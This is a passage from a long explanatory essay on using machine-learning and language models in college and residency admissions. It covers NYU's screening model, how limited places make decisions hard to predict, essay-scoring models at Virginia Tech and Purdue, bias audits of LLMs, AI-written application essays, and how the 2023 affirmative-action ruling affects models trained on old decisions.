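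A study of one internal medicine programme used 8,243 applications from the 2018, 2019 and 2020 cycles. The label was whether the programme's reviewers had invited the applicant to interview. They had invited 1,235 people, or 15 percent. The model used more than 60 inputs and the same family of methods as the undergraduate study. On the fifth of applicants held back for testing, its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was .95, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen invited applicant above a randomly chosen uninvited one. Without USMLE scores, the figure was .94.

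In an interview with *Academic Medicine*, which published the work, Burk-Rafel called that measure "a little falsely high" when most applicants are rejected (*Transcript for Using Machine Learning in Residency Applicant Screening*, 2021). He preferred a second measure, which is roughly the average share of the model's picks who had been invited as the cut-off moves down the ranking. On that measure the model scored .76 with the exam scores and .72 without, while guessing would score .15. So the programme could have dropped the scores and still predicted its own invitations nearly as well. This doesn't make the predictions fairer, since information about the applicant's medical school was an important input and may have carried some of the same advantages.

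Burk-Rafel also described how a programme might use the tool to screen people out. With 2,000 applications and 300 interviews, the model could remove about 1,500 files and be right for about 98 percent of them, but removing files at random would be right for 85 percent. The cut-off in the example keeps 91 percent of the people whom reviewers would invite, so it would lose about 27 of the 300 before anybody had read their applications.

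NYU instead used the model after reviewers had gone through the applications as usual. The programme directors used it to look again at rejected applicants, and in the 2021 cycle they invited 20 of them. By the time of the interview, they had done this for two cycles. When the directors asked themselves why they had missed these applicants, the reason was often a less prestigious medical school or a lower exam score.

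A model of the reviewers can find people they missed because, like Dawes's formulas, it applies their usual preferences without the noise. A second reading can then establish whether the reviewers made a mistake or noticed something the model didn't account for. The model would also have kept any consistent preference against certain schools. Burk-Rafel says the directors dealt with this partly by deciding themselves that they had invited too few of some types of applicant, then using the model to find the strongest within each type. Twenty invitations is also a small number beside the 400 or so the programme had been sending each year, and the count doesn't measure how those 20 applicants did.

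Burk-Rafel warned other programmes against training AI "on broken processes". He suggested having reviewers read a subset of files properly and training the model on those decisions. He called NYU's own tool a pilot that might not continue. A 2025 review, *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education*, still describes the tool by citing the 20 overlooked candidates. In 2021 Burk-Rafel had said that adding applicants' written accounts of their experiences improved the model, but the NYU team's follow-up paper, *Advancing Holistic Review During Residency Application*, by Mahtani, Reinstein and colleagues, found that this made no difference to overall performance.

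Research on residency selection still mostly judges tools by how well they agree with reviewers. Sumner, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Residency Application Evaluation*, reviewed 12 studies and found that nine mentioned bias but only three examined demographic factors. The Association of American Medical Colleges' guidance, *Use Case 2*, describes tools that learn from past interview selections and cautions that an invitation may not reflect an applicant's true potential. Some newer tools do not start from past decisions. *Artificial Intelligence Screening for Emergency Medicine Residency Applications* (2026) describes one that scores applicants in ten areas chosen in advance, though its developers still compared it with faculty screening.

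### When the other applicants change

Both the undergraduate study and the NYU study tested their models on a random fifth of the applications, drawn from the same pool as the training data. The test applicants had therefore competed with the training applicants for the same places. A college that uses a model next year will have different applicants. This difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

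Lee and colleagues acknowledge that everyone in their data had to submit test scores, and that different people may apply once a college drops that requirement. They suggest giving more weight to past applicants who resemble the new ones. This can help if only the mix of files changes and the committee would still make the same decision on any given file. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026) show in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* that when places are limited, the decision on a given file can change too, even if the committee follows the same rule every year.

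Suppose a programme has three places. It gives two to the applicants with the highest maths scores and the third to whoever has the highest English score among the rest. Five people apply each year. In the second year, four of them have the same scores as Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev had in the first, so the table reuses those names. The last two columns show two versions of the second year, one with Farah as the new fifth applicant and one with Gus.

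| Applicant | Maths | English | Year 1 | Year 2 with Farah | Year 2 with Gus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 60 | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| Ben | 85 | 70 | Admitted | Rejected | Admitted |
| Cara | 80 | 75 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Dev | 60 | 80 | Admitted | Admitted | Rejected |
| Eli | 70 | 50 | Rejected | – | – |
| Farah | 95 | 55 | – | Admitted | – |
| Gus | 50 | 95 | – | – | Admitted |

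Ben loses out on a maths place to Farah, and Dev loses out on the English place to Gus. A change in who applies can also help someone. If Ana had not applied in the second year and the newcomer had been no stronger than Eli, Cara would have got the second maths place.

Suppose a model has learned the first year's decisions perfectly. If it admits everyone like Ana, Ben and Dev, and also admits Farah because she is stronger in maths than any of them, it will admit four people to three places. The programme could instead rank everyone by the model's score and take the top three. But no single ranking can get both later years right, however much data the programme collects, because Dev must rank above Ben in the year with Farah and below him in the year with Gus.

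### The general result

Dong and colleagues describe a committee as a function $C$ that takes the whole pool of applicants $X$ and returns the set it admits, $C(X)$. A standard model works on one applicant at a time. It calculates a score $s(x)$ and predicts admission if

$$s(x)\ge t$$

where the cut-off $t$ is fixed. Such a model can't represent a committee with $q$ places that fills as many of them as it can. To see why, take two separate groups of $q$ applicants. If either group applies alone, everyone in it gets in. If both apply together, there are $2q$ people for $q$ places, so at least $q$ of them must now be rejected. The fixed cut-off gives each person the same answer in both situations.

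Ranking the applicants and admitting the top $q$ amounts to letting the cut-off depend on the pool:

$$s(x)\ge t_q(X)$$

Here $t_q(X)$ is the score of the applicant in position $q$. This solves the problem if the committee's choices follow one ranking, and Dong and colleagues prove that it fails otherwise. They describe other committees with two measures. Instability is the largest number of existing applicants whose results can change when one person joins the pool. Variability, which they define for committees with an instability of 1, is the number of different admitted applicants who could lose a place, depending on who the newcomer is. A committee that follows one ranking has a value of 1 on both. The programme in the example has an instability of 1 and a variability of 2, because a newcomer displaces at most one person, who could be Ben or Dev.

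Instability rises when applicants are worth more together than separately. Dong and colleagues consider a music programme that wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists. It has run out of cellists, so it has rejected some violinists and filled its remaining places with bassists. If one more cellist applies, the programme admits the new cellist and one of the rejected violinists and drops two bassists, which changes the results of three existing applicants. If the programme were assembling string quartets, one newcomer could change the results of seven. A newcomer can also change results without being admitted. For example, a university might admit an applicant for an unusual hobby, but reject both applicants if the newcomer shares it.

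### A test with New York's high schools

To measure the effect, Dong and colleagues needed to hold a committee's rule fixed while the applicants changed. Human committees don't allow this, but New York City's public high schools come close to allowing it because most programmes publish the rules they use to rank applicants. The data covered 199 programmes, with 107,128 applications in 2021 and 104,501 in 2022.

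Some of these programmes rank applicants in one list, by grades or by lottery. Others fill separate sets of seats for students with low, medium and high grades, or reserve seats under a diversity scheme. The most complicated programmes use six lists. Each programme's variability equals its number of lists. The researchers also invented a few rules for comparison. One admitted everybody with a lottery number below a fixed value, so applicants didn't compete. Another tried to pair students who had high grades with students who had low grades, and had an instability of 5.

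They used a simulator to apply the 2022 rules to the 2021 and 2022 applicants. It reproduced 98.79 percent of the real outcomes in 2022 and 91.47 percent in 2021, when some schools had used different rules. They then fitted a logistic regression to each programme's simulated 2021 decisions, with inputs chosen to make learning as easy as possible. Finally, they replaced the 2021 applicants with 2022 applicants a tenth at a time, recalculated who would get in, and compared those applicants with the ones the model ranked highest.

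Accuracy stayed roughly level where applicants did not compete, and barely fell for programmes with one list. It fell further for programmes with two or more lists, although six lists were not much worse than three, and it fell most for the rule that paired students. Dong and colleagues present these losses as graphs and don't give numbers in the text, so the experiment is better evidence for how the rules rank by lost accuracy than for how much accuracy any particular college would lose.

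The models' predictions also got worse for the 2021 applicants who were still in the pool, even though the models had been trained on them. These applicants were now competing with new people, so the correct answers for some of them had changed. In ordinary distribution shift, by contrast, a model does badly on unfamiliar cases but as well as before on familiar ones.

Ranking applicants in a single list was not always enough to keep a model accurate. In 2022, when more than half of the students were in the top grade band, models of grade-based programmes did much worse with a fixed cut-off than with ranking. They also did worse with boosted decision trees, which both the undergraduate and the residency studies used. Trees tend to give similar applicants identical scores, which makes it hard for a school to choose between many students in the same band.

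New York has a tool that tells families whether a child's chance at a school is high, medium or low. According to Dong and colleagues, it simulates the schools' rules on possible pools of applicants instead of learning from past decisions, which avoids the problem they describe. The tool can still give wrong odds for other reasons. Chalkbeat's *NYC extends high school application deadline after tech glitch* (2024) reported that, in the tool's first season, officials said about 1,500 students might have acted on incorrect odds for two popular Manhattan schools. The city gave them until 10 January to reconsider. Simulation would not work for a committee that reads essays and argues about each applicant, because the committee has no published rule.

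### What a past decision records

The label "admitted" means that a committee chose someone from a particular group of applicants for a particular number of places. A model fitted only to files and labels predicts that choice from the applicant's file, without accounting for the other applicants or the number of places. This probably does little harm at the college in the undergraduate study, which Dong and colleagues say uses a predictive model to group and order files for human review, because a few additional strong applicants among 13,000 will rarely push a good file out of the top half. It would do much more harm in a small doctoral programme with two places in each field, or in any programme that used a model's fixed cut-off to reject people.

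Testing a model on a random split of past applications hides the effect of changes in competition between cycles, because the competition is the same in the training and test sets. The NYU team had three cycles of data and could have fitted the model to the first two and tested it on the third. Waters and Miikkulainen did test GRADE on a later season than those it was trained on, a harder test that corresponds to how a department would use a model.

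A changing applicant pool also makes committees look less consistent than they are. Ben's file is identical in both years of the example but has opposite results, even though the programme applied its rule perfectly each time. In Dawes's account, this would count as inconsistency, and a model that averaged it away would improve on the committee. Here, averaging would make the model worse at following the programme's rule. Anyone investigating bias would also need to know who else applied, because a group's selection rate may fall from one year to the next if the committee becomes less fair or if the group faces stronger competition for the same places.

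This problem affects readers' scores for individual files less than it affects final decisions. A reader can give the top mark to any number of applicants, but a committee with three places can admit only three.

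## Models that copy human ratings of essays

A reader's score for one part of a file is a narrower label than the committee's decision. It depends on that part of the file, the marking instructions and the reader's judgement, but not on who else applied. A model trained on readers' leadership scores can estimate how much leadership a reader would find in a new essay, but the college still has to decide how much leadership should count.

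Training a model on essay scores instead of final decisions keeps some of the committee's preferences out of it. Lee and colleagues' model of final decisions put nearly all children of alumni in its top group, because the committee had favoured them. Readers who don't know that an applicant's parents are alumni can't favour the applicant for it, so a model fitted to their scores can't learn that preference unless the essay itself reveals the connection.

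### Seven qualities in 150 words

In *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (2023), Lira, Gardner and colleagues tried this with 309,594 applications submitted through the Common Application in 2008 and 2009. Each contained an essay of up to 150 words about an activity or job. Five research assistants and, separately, 36 admissions officers read 3,131 of the essays and marked which of seven qualities each one showed: prosocial purpose (wanting to help others), leadership, teamwork, learning, perseverance, intrinsic motivation and goal pursuit. The other 306,463 had no human ratings.

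The researchers started with RoBERTa, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia to predict missing words. They trained it further on the same task using unrated application essays, then fine-tuned it, adjusting its parameters to match the human ratings. They built a separate model for each combination of quality and rater type. Each model estimates the probability that a rater of that type would find that quality in a given essay.

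| | Research assistants | Admissions officers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of model with raters, by quality | .59 to .86 | .45 to .80 |
| Essays with several raters: one rater with another | .69 | .28 |
| Same essays: model with raters | .74 | .60 |
| Predicting graduation from the unrated essays (area under the curve) | .560 | .576 |

The models agreed with the raters better than the raters agreed with each other, much as Rorer's formulas did with noisy simulated judges. The officers' low agreement limits how well any model can match them. If two officers correlate .28, a model that perfectly captured what they have in common would correlate only about .53 with either one and .66 with their average, so .60 is near the most a model could achieve. The research assistants had trained until they agreed closely with one of the authors, while the officers had read some definitions and practised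 on one essay.

Lira and colleagues also checked whether the models worked equally well for different groups. For models trained on the research assistants' ratings, the average correlation was .74 for women and .73 for men. Differences between groups were significant in 13 percent of the comparisons for research assistants and 9 percent of those for officers, and about half of these favoured the disadvantaged group. In the unrated essays, the scores of different demographic groups differed by an average of 0.05 or 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 for standardised test scores.

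The model trained on the research assistants' ratings scored women 0.26 standard deviations higher than men on prosocial purpose. The assistants' own ratings had a gap of about the same size. The model would copy this gap whether women wrote more about helping people or the raters recognised it more readily in women's writing.

The link to graduation is real but weak. About 78 percent of the students in the larger sample finished a degree within six years. The officers' model had an area under the curve of .576, not far above the .5 expected from guessing. Adding test scores, activities and family background raised the figure to .69. This evidence avoids much of the selective labels problem because national records showed whether students graduated from any four-year college, even if a particular college had rejected them.

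The officers disagreed with each other far more than the assistants did, yet the model trained on the officers' ratings predicted graduation slightly better. Training raters to agree makes their scores easier to copy, but it may also teach them to ignore useful information in the essays.

### Which biases survive

The content and style of an essay reveal a lot about family background. A study of 60,000 applications to the University of California, *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income* (2021), found that the essays were more closely related to income than SAT scores were. Lira and colleagues suggest that personal qualities are spread more evenly across groups than topics or word choice are, though the essays they studied were also shorter and came from a wider range of colleges.

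The choice of label probably matters too. Lira and colleagues trained another model to predict graduation directly from the essays. It scored .626, while predictions from the seven qualities scored .557 or .568 in the same test. The extra accuracy must come from something in the essays besides those qualities. Family background is an obvious candidate, since students with two college-educated parents had odds of graduating about a third higher than students with none, even after controlling for test scores. A college that trained its model on graduation to improve its predictions might therefore bring back the family advantage that training on the seven qualities had mostly kept out.

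Raters can still be unfair about the essay itself. The leadership model relied heavily on words such as "president", "leader" and "captain", which are more likely to describe someone who ran a school club than someone who ran a household. Suppose 100 applicants from a rich district and 100 from a poor one have all shown leadership, but 60 from the rich district and 30 from the poor one held a formal title. If raters recognise leadership in 90 percent of the essays by applicants who held a title and 50 percent of the rest, they will credit 74 applicants from the rich district and 62 from the poor one. A model that copied every rating would agree perfectly with the raters in both districts, so the comparison of correlations would not reveal the unfairness.

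Comparing the groups' average scores would reveal the 12-point gap. Lira and colleagues also compared averages and found mostly small differences, which is reassuring. But equal averages are fair only if the groups are equally strong in the quality being measured, and nobody had an independent measure of that quality.

Someone also has to choose the qualities. Columbia University began requiring a personal essay about a century ago and had officers judge essays for "good character", at a time when its dean worried about the growing number of Jewish students. Lira and colleagues argue that separate, defined ratings leave less room for such abuse than one secret judgement of character. That seems right, because an auditor can at least compare an essay with the definition of leadership. But a college could still choose qualities, or weights for them, that favour the applicants it already prefers.

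A model can also learn the wrong rule from good ratings. The model that rates prosocial purpose gives an extremely high score to the sentence "I donated heroin to the children's shelter". No rater would make that mistake, and it could easily go unnoticed in a test on real essays, since applicants don't write such things.

### Virginia Tech's essay reader

Virginia Tech (2025) announced in July 2025 that it would use a model to help score applicants' essays, starting with the 2025–26 season. The announcement followed three years of development and a record 57,622 first-year applications. Louis Hickman, a psychologist and one of Lira's co-authors, leads the research team behind the model. Applicants write four short essays. Previously, two people scored each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third stepped in if their scores differed by more than four points. Under the new system, one person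 and the model score each essay, and a second person steps in if the scores differ by more than two points.

Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) describe a large language model that the university's researchers trained, tested for accuracy and fairness, and validated using internal resources. According to Juan Espinoza, the vice provost in charge of enrolment, the model was trained on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric (Gecker, 2025, *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, Associated Press). The labels were presumably the scores that readers had given those essays, although Espinoza did not mention scores. The university says that the model only confirms the human reader's score and that people make every admissions decision.

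The two-point rule is a good check on noise. If a tired reader gives a strong essay a 5 and the model gives it a 9, somebody else will look at the essay. The rule also catches a reader with a prejudice that most past readers didn't share, but it does much less about a prejudice that was common among them.

Suppose past readers consistently gave essays about a paid job two points less than equally good essays about a school club. The model learns this and gives a 7 to a job essay that deserves a 9. A reader with the same prejudice also gives it a 7, so the rule doesn't call for another reader. A fair reader gives it a 9, but a two-point gap isn't enough to call for one either. The essay gets another reading only if the human reader is generous enough to give it a 10. Two human readers could also share the prejudice, but before the same model read every essay, an applicant had some chance of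 drawing two unprejudiced readers from Virginia Tech's pool of about 200.

The announcement and the FAQs don't explain how the university combines two scores that are close together. In the example, averaging a fair reader's 9 with the model's 7 would lower the applicant's score to 8. Nor do the announcement and the FAQs explain whether readers see the model's score before giving their own, a question that also arose over GRADE.

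The model can score about 250,000 essays in under an hour, while a person averages two minutes on each. Gecker reports that Espinoza estimated a saving of at least 8,000 hours, roughly the time one person would need to read 250,000 essays. The previous year's applicants would have written about 230,000 essays, which would take one person about 7,700 hours to read. The second readings that the new rule triggers reduce the saving, while dropping the old third readings increases it. The net saving could therefore be a little above or below that figure, but it is large in either case.

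Espinoza expected applicants to hear a month sooner, in late January. In October 2026 Virginia Tech reported that it had met its goals for the incoming class, with 7,495 first-year students from a record 58,052 applications. This suggests the process handled the volume. It doesn't show how often the model and the readers disagreed, or whether they disagreed more about some groups of applicants than others. Those numbers would be more useful for judging the tool, and the university should have them because the two-point rule requires it to compare the scores.

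### Asking a general model to score

Instead of training a model on its own archive, a college can give a general language model a rubric and an essay and ask for a score. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes how Purdue University did this for its 2026 summer research programme. About 1,200 of 3,000 applications met the eligibility rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored each applicant's statement from 0 to 3 on six points, such as initiative and problem solving, and had to quote the statement to support each score. The whole batch took 4.6 hours and cost $25.

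The developers found that the model did better with descriptions of observable behaviour. An earlier rubric, written for human graders, used phrases such as "contagious enthusiasm". The new one used criteria such as whether the applicant had applied for opportunities through a competitive process. Changes like this can help human readers too, as Harvard's government department found when it attached descriptions to its scores.

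The scores still reflected some local judgement. The programme coordinator scored about three statements at each of three levels, and the developers gave these to the model as examples and revised the prompt until its scores matched the coordinator's. Virginia Tech used far more past ratings, but here one person's view of about nine essays influenced 1,200 scores. Matching scores on the same essays that guided the revisions is also a weak test, and Aggarwal and colleagues did not formally compare the model with human graders or audit it for fairness.

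They stress that the model did not shortlist anyone. The coordinator reviewed the results in order of score and flagged promising applicants, which took about four hours. For 1,200 applicants, that is an average of 12 seconds each, for statements of 500 to 2,000 words. The coordinator probably spent much longer on some statements and hardly any time on others, and the model's ranking must have strongly influenced which ones got more time.

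A weak applicant's score also depended quite heavily on which model the university used. Aggarwal and colleagues compared scores from GPT-5.2 with those from two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. On average, the highest and lowest of the three scores differed by about two points or less for statements that GPT-5.2 scored at 13 or more out of 18, and by four points or more for those it scored below 10.

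The general training of these models also affects which applicants they favour. A developer trains a language model on a large collection of text and then adjusts how it responds, and either step can have this effect. Leaving out a college's past decisions removes one source of bias, but the college then relies on preferences that it didn't choose and can't find in its records.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) measured some of these preferences in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*. They created 30,000 artificial applicants whose grades, test scores, activities and family circumstances followed patterns in real US data. They asked four small open models (versions of Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Llama) to act as admissions committee members at 60 colleges and admit or reject the applicants. This took 4.8 million prompts, half of which stated the college's exact acceptance rate and half only a range.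 About 240,000 more prompts also asked for a short explanation.

All the models tended to favour applicants who were the first in their family to attend college or whose low income qualified them for a fee waiver. When the prompt gave only a range of acceptance rates, a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by between 1.86 and 5.87, depending on the model, with academic performance held constant. At the most selective colleges, Gemma admitted 27 percent of the academically strongest applicants from the poorest fifth, more than four times its rate for equally strong applicants from the richest fifth. Nghiem and colleagues call this a stark contrast to real admissions, which often work against these groups. They also found a small preference for applicants from private schools and richer areas.

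Some colleges would like the preference for poorer applicants, but it was far from stable. Gemma's admission rate at moderately selective colleges fell from 74.2 to 33.3 percent when the prompt gave an exact acceptance rate. Llama rejected almost everybody until the researchers asked it to explain its decisions, then admitted a plausible share. Asking for explanations also changed many individual decisions. According to the paper's abstract, explanations strengthened the preference for poorer applicants, but in its statistical analysis, the effects of fee waivers and first-generation status generally weakened.

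The audit used profiles without essays, and its models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so it can't show what preferences GPT-5.2 would have at Purdue. It does show that a model can have strong preferences without being given a college's past decisions. A college also can't assume that an audit of one version applies to the next. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites comparisons of student selection in which the size and even the direction of the bias changed between versions.

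*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (2025) used a public collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays and asked GPT-4o to score them and to guess each writer's sex and first language. Its scoring errors for non-native English speakers were larger when it correctly identified them as non-native. The guess may not have caused the larger errors, since essays with more signs of a second language are easier to identify and may also be harder to score. Still, removing an applicant's name and nationality wouldn't be enough to hide their language background, because a model can infer it from the writing.

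### When applicants use AI

Lira's essays predate ChatGPT by more than a decade, so the correlations describe how the models handled essays written without it, and applicants now write differently. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) covers 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. The programme banned generative AI, but by 2025 a commercial detector flagged at least one essay as mainly AI-written in 56 percent of applications. The figure was 69.3 percent for international applicants and 38.6 percent for domestic ones.

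The detector flagged almost nothing written before ChatGPT, so false alarms probably explain little of this. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, a study of 3,000 essays, likewise found that essays by applicants who needed a US visa looked less human-written, but it found no significant difference by socioeconomic status.

Essay quality rose after ChatGPT appeared, especially among international applicants. Grammar, style and clarity improved more than substance. A model that learned from older essays to associate polished writing with high scores will still reward polish, even though the applicant may not have supplied it. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill has a similar problem with a simpler tool. Its student newspaper reported in January 2025 that the university used AI to evaluate the grammar and writing style of applicants'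 essays, the qualities a chatbot can most easily supply. Gecker says this brought a barrage of complaints.

Models that infer applicants' backgrounds from their essays may also misclassify applicants who submit AI-written ones. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) describes classifiers trained on real applicants' essays and tested on essays by several language models. The classifiers attributed between 74 and 90 percent of the AI-written essays to applicants with college-educated parents, although only about half of the real applicants had college-educated parents. They also attributed most of the AI-written essays to private school applicants, who made up about 15 percent of the real ones. An older model may therefore classify a poor applicant who uses a chatbot as well-off. The applicant would benefit if the model favoured essays written in that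 style, but a college using the model to find disadvantaged applicants would be more likely to miss this one.

Human readers have changed too. Isley and colleagues estimate that in 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points relative to otherwise similar applicants. Applicants who used AI submitted 2.3 such essays on average, so their average loss was about 3.5 points. The estimated loss rose to about 6 points after also adjusting for essay quality, because the AI-written essays were better written and this had offset part of the penalty. The analysis accounted for hundreds of facts from the applicants' files, but a factor it left out could still explain part of the difference.

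In a separate experiment, five of the programme's admissions officers rated essays and guessed which were AI-written. They did better than chance but made many mistakes. Of the essays they suspected, the detector classed about a third as human-written. Officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even when the analysis controlled for quality. When it also controlled for suspicion, whether AI had written an essay made no detectable difference to its rating.

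A model fitted to scores from before 2023 won't reflect readers' new suspicion of AI. At Virginia Tech, a reader who marked an essay down for sounding like a chatbot might differ from that model by more than two points, which would bring in a second person. A model retrained on recent scores could learn to mark down every essay with that style, including those that people wrote without help. International applicants would probably be hurt most, since they use AI more.

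Les Perelman, who studied automated writing assessment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Higher Ed Dive that students would have even more reason to generate essays by machine if machines read them. Some colleges are looking for evidence that is harder to generate by machine. At the California Institute of Technology, an AI chatbot interviews applicants on video about research projects they submit, and faculty review the recordings. The public policy programme overhauled its admissions process in the 2025 cycle after seeing Isley and colleagues' results, so its decisions from that year came from a different process than its earlier ones.

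## When the law changes after the training data were made

On 29 June 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* and a companion case against the University of North Carolina that race-conscious admissions violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Colleges had to follow new rules from the next admissions season, but their archives still held decisions made under the old ones. A model trained on those archives learns rules that the college may no longer apply.

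### What the ruling forbids and allows

A college may no longer favour or disfavour an applicant because of race. According to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023), the Court objected to comparing an incoming class's racial makeup with an outside measure, such as the general population, and likened this to racial balancing, which is unconstitutional.

Colleges may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, but only if it relates to a quality of character or an ability the applicant would bring to the university. For example, an applicant who organised other students after a racist incident at school could get credit for leadership or courage, but one who only mentions belonging to a minority could not get credit for that. Faegre Drinker adds that colleges may not use essays to bring back the old system. They may still weigh other circumstances,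 and a legal commentary on JD Supra mentions socioeconomic background.

### What an older archive contains

Before 2023, a committee could lawfully give some weight to race, and some went further, as Harvard's government department did with its separate list in 1993. The same committees also disadvantaged some applicants for reasons nobody had examined. The label "admitted" or "rejected" combines both effects, and deleting the race column doesn't separate them.

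Suppose a committee used to score applicants out of 100. It added 10 points for minority applicants. Because it valued advanced maths, it also took 4 points off applicants whose high schools did not teach calculus, even though they could not have taken it there. The deduction would hurt minority applicants more than others. *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) cites federal figures showing that 38 percent of public high schools with high Black and Hispanic enrolment offer calculus, compared with 50 percent of all public high schools.

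Suppose also that minority applicants make up 30 percent of applicants from schools without calculus and 10 percent of the rest, and that the groups are otherwise alike. The college deletes race and fits a new model to the old scores. The model can give only one adjustment to each type of school, so it learns the average adjustment for applicants from that type.

| Applicant | Old committee's adjustment | New model's adjustment |
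|---|---|---|
| Minority, school without calculus | +6 | −1 |
| Minority, school with calculus | +10 | +1 |
| Other, school without calculus | −4 | −1 |
| Other, school with calculus | 0 | +1 |

The model treats applicants from the same type of school alike, whatever their race. But it takes 2 points off applicants from schools without calculus, relative to those from other schools, whereas the committee took off 4. Part of the old racial preference now benefits everyone at the schools where minority applicants were more common, and it offsets half of the old penalty. Nobody could discover this by looking at the weight of −2.

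Lee, Harvey and colleagues suggest that training on such decisions could arguably violate the ruling, because the model would carry affirmative action forward. As a possible alternative, they trained models to predict a merged label that grouped admitted and wait-listed applicants together. This would hide the effect of race if race had only moved applicants from the waiting list to the admitted group, but not entirely if it had also moved some from rejection to the waiting list. Removing race from these models again lowered the minority share of the top-ranked group, so the merged label probably still reflected the old preference.

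Essays are also difficult because a model fitted to old decisions learns only that certain words went with admission. A human reader can try to reward courage without rewarding race, but the model cannot distinguish an applicant whose story impressed the committee from one whose race counted in the decision. Models trained on ratings of separate qualities, such as Lira's, are easier to reconcile with the ruling, since a college can at least ask raters to score only leadership.

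A college could also discard everything from before the ruling, and might lose little accuracy. In a field experiment by Lee, Alvero and colleagues at a selective university, a model trained on one season had an area under the curve of .869, and one trained on two seasons had .878. A small programme with a few hundred applicants a year would probably lose more. Newer decisions also reflect some older disadvantages. A committee that stopped considering race in 2023 but still marked applicants down for not taking calculus would teach the model the full 4-point penalty.

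### Removing race from a ranking

Lee, Harvey and colleagues tested the simplest response to the ruling, which is to keep the old archive and delete race from it. They used 59,833 regular-round applications to a selective, engineering-focused university over four seasons. The university had begun ordering files by a model's predictions after it stopped requiring test scores. A seasonal reader and then a member of the admissions staff read each application.

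The researchers trained their models on 44,293 applications from the first three seasons and tested them on 15,540 from 2022–23. The committee decided on all of these applications before the ruling. The models used the same general method as the 2023 undergraduate study. Their inputs came from the Common Application and did not include transcripts or recommendation letters.

Lee, Harvey and colleagues first built a model with every available input. They then made three reduced versions:

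- one without the 12 inputs that described race and ethnicity;
- one without the applicant's intended major, to see what losing a different important input would do;
- one without 29 inputs that applicants can't control, including race, sex, citizenship, family finances, parents' education and type of school.

For each version, they looked at the 20 percent of applicants with the highest predicted chance of admission, about 3,100 people, whose applications the admissions office wanted to read first. The table shows the make-up of this group in percentages. An applicant counts as low-income if the Common Application waived the fee.

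| Group | Under-represented minorities | Low-income | First in family at college | Admitted or wait-listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top group, all inputs | 53 | 31 | 27 | 47 |
| Top group, no race | 20 | 26 | 26 | 49 |
| Top group, no major | 52 | 32 | 29 | 46 |
| Top group, no uncontrollable traits | 15 | 16 | 11 | 46 |
| *All applicants in the test season* | 16 | 32 | 20 | 21 |

The model with all inputs closely reproduced the old policy. Under-represented minorities made up 53 percent of its top group and 51 percent of the people the committee admitted. The percentages imply that the model put about 65 percent of minority applicants in the top group, compared with 11 percent of everyone else. Without race as an input, the figures were about 25 and 19 percent. Removing the intended major made almost no difference to the minority share, so the fall after removing race is not simply the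 result of losing an important input.

The share of low-income applicants also fell, even though the model could still use fee waivers. When the researchers removed all 29 uncontrollable traits, that share fell to half its original level, and the share of applicants who were the first in their family to attend college fell by more than half. The ruling doesn't require a college to remove all these traits. A cautious college that deleted every sensitive column would lose information about hardship that it may lawfully consider.

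These figures describe who gets read first. Lee, Harvey and colleagues argue that reading order affects admission because, according to the admissions staff, officers add good applicants to the class as they read and may fill it before they reach the later files. The argument is plausible, but the study couldn't measure the effect. The field experiment at the same university gives some reason to expect a smaller effect. There, the model trained on two seasons scored minority and first-generation applicants somewhat higher than the other model did, and Lee, Alvero and colleagues found no resulting difference in admissions. But those score differences were modest, whereas removing race moved more than a thousand minority applicants out of the top group.

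Who a college admits also depends on how applicants and colleges respond to the ruling. Applicants may write more about their backgrounds in essays, and colleges may give more weight to income. By the time Lee, Harvey and colleagues published, many selective colleges had reported lower minority enrolment, some much lower, but others had not.

### How the study measured merit

The paper's title also says that ending affirmative action does not improve academic merit. Lee, Harvey and colleagues measured merit in two ways. One was the share of the top group that the committee had admitted or wait-listed, since they reasoned that wait-listed applicants would have been admitted if there had been room. The other was the average SAT or ACT percentile among applicants who submitted scores.

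Both measures rose slightly when the researchers removed race, and neither rise was likely to be due to chance. The share admitted or wait-listed went from 47 to 49 percent, or roughly 60 more people. The average test percentile went from 97.0 to 97.8, which Lee, Harvey and colleagues compare to the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. Though small, both changes went in the direction that opponents of affirmative action would predict.

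The average also understates the difference between the applicants who entered the top group and those they replaced. The minority share fell by 33 percentage points, so at least a third of the group must have changed. If exactly a third changed, and the people who moved were as likely as others to submit scores, the newcomers scored about 2.4 percentile points higher than those they replaced, or about 60 SAT points in this part of the scale. That gap is still modest among strong applicants, but it is six times the difference in the paper's comparison.

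Neither measure is an independent test of merit. The first depends on the judgement of the committee whose decisions trained the model. The second avoids that problem but leaves out about a third of applicants, who chose not to submit scores or had none. The study didn't follow applicants into college, so it can't show whether either version of the top group would have earned better grades. It found that removing race changed the group's racial make-up a great deal, with little change in its test scores.

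### Chance in who ranks highly

Lee, Harvey and colleagues then asked how much an individual's place in the top group depended on accidents of modelling. They drew 1,000 random samples from the training applications, each the same size as the original set, with some applications appearing more than once and others not at all. They trained a model on each sample and recorded which test applicants it put in its top 20 percent. If $M_1$ of the $M$ models put an applicant in the top group and $M_0$ did not, the applicant's self-consistency is

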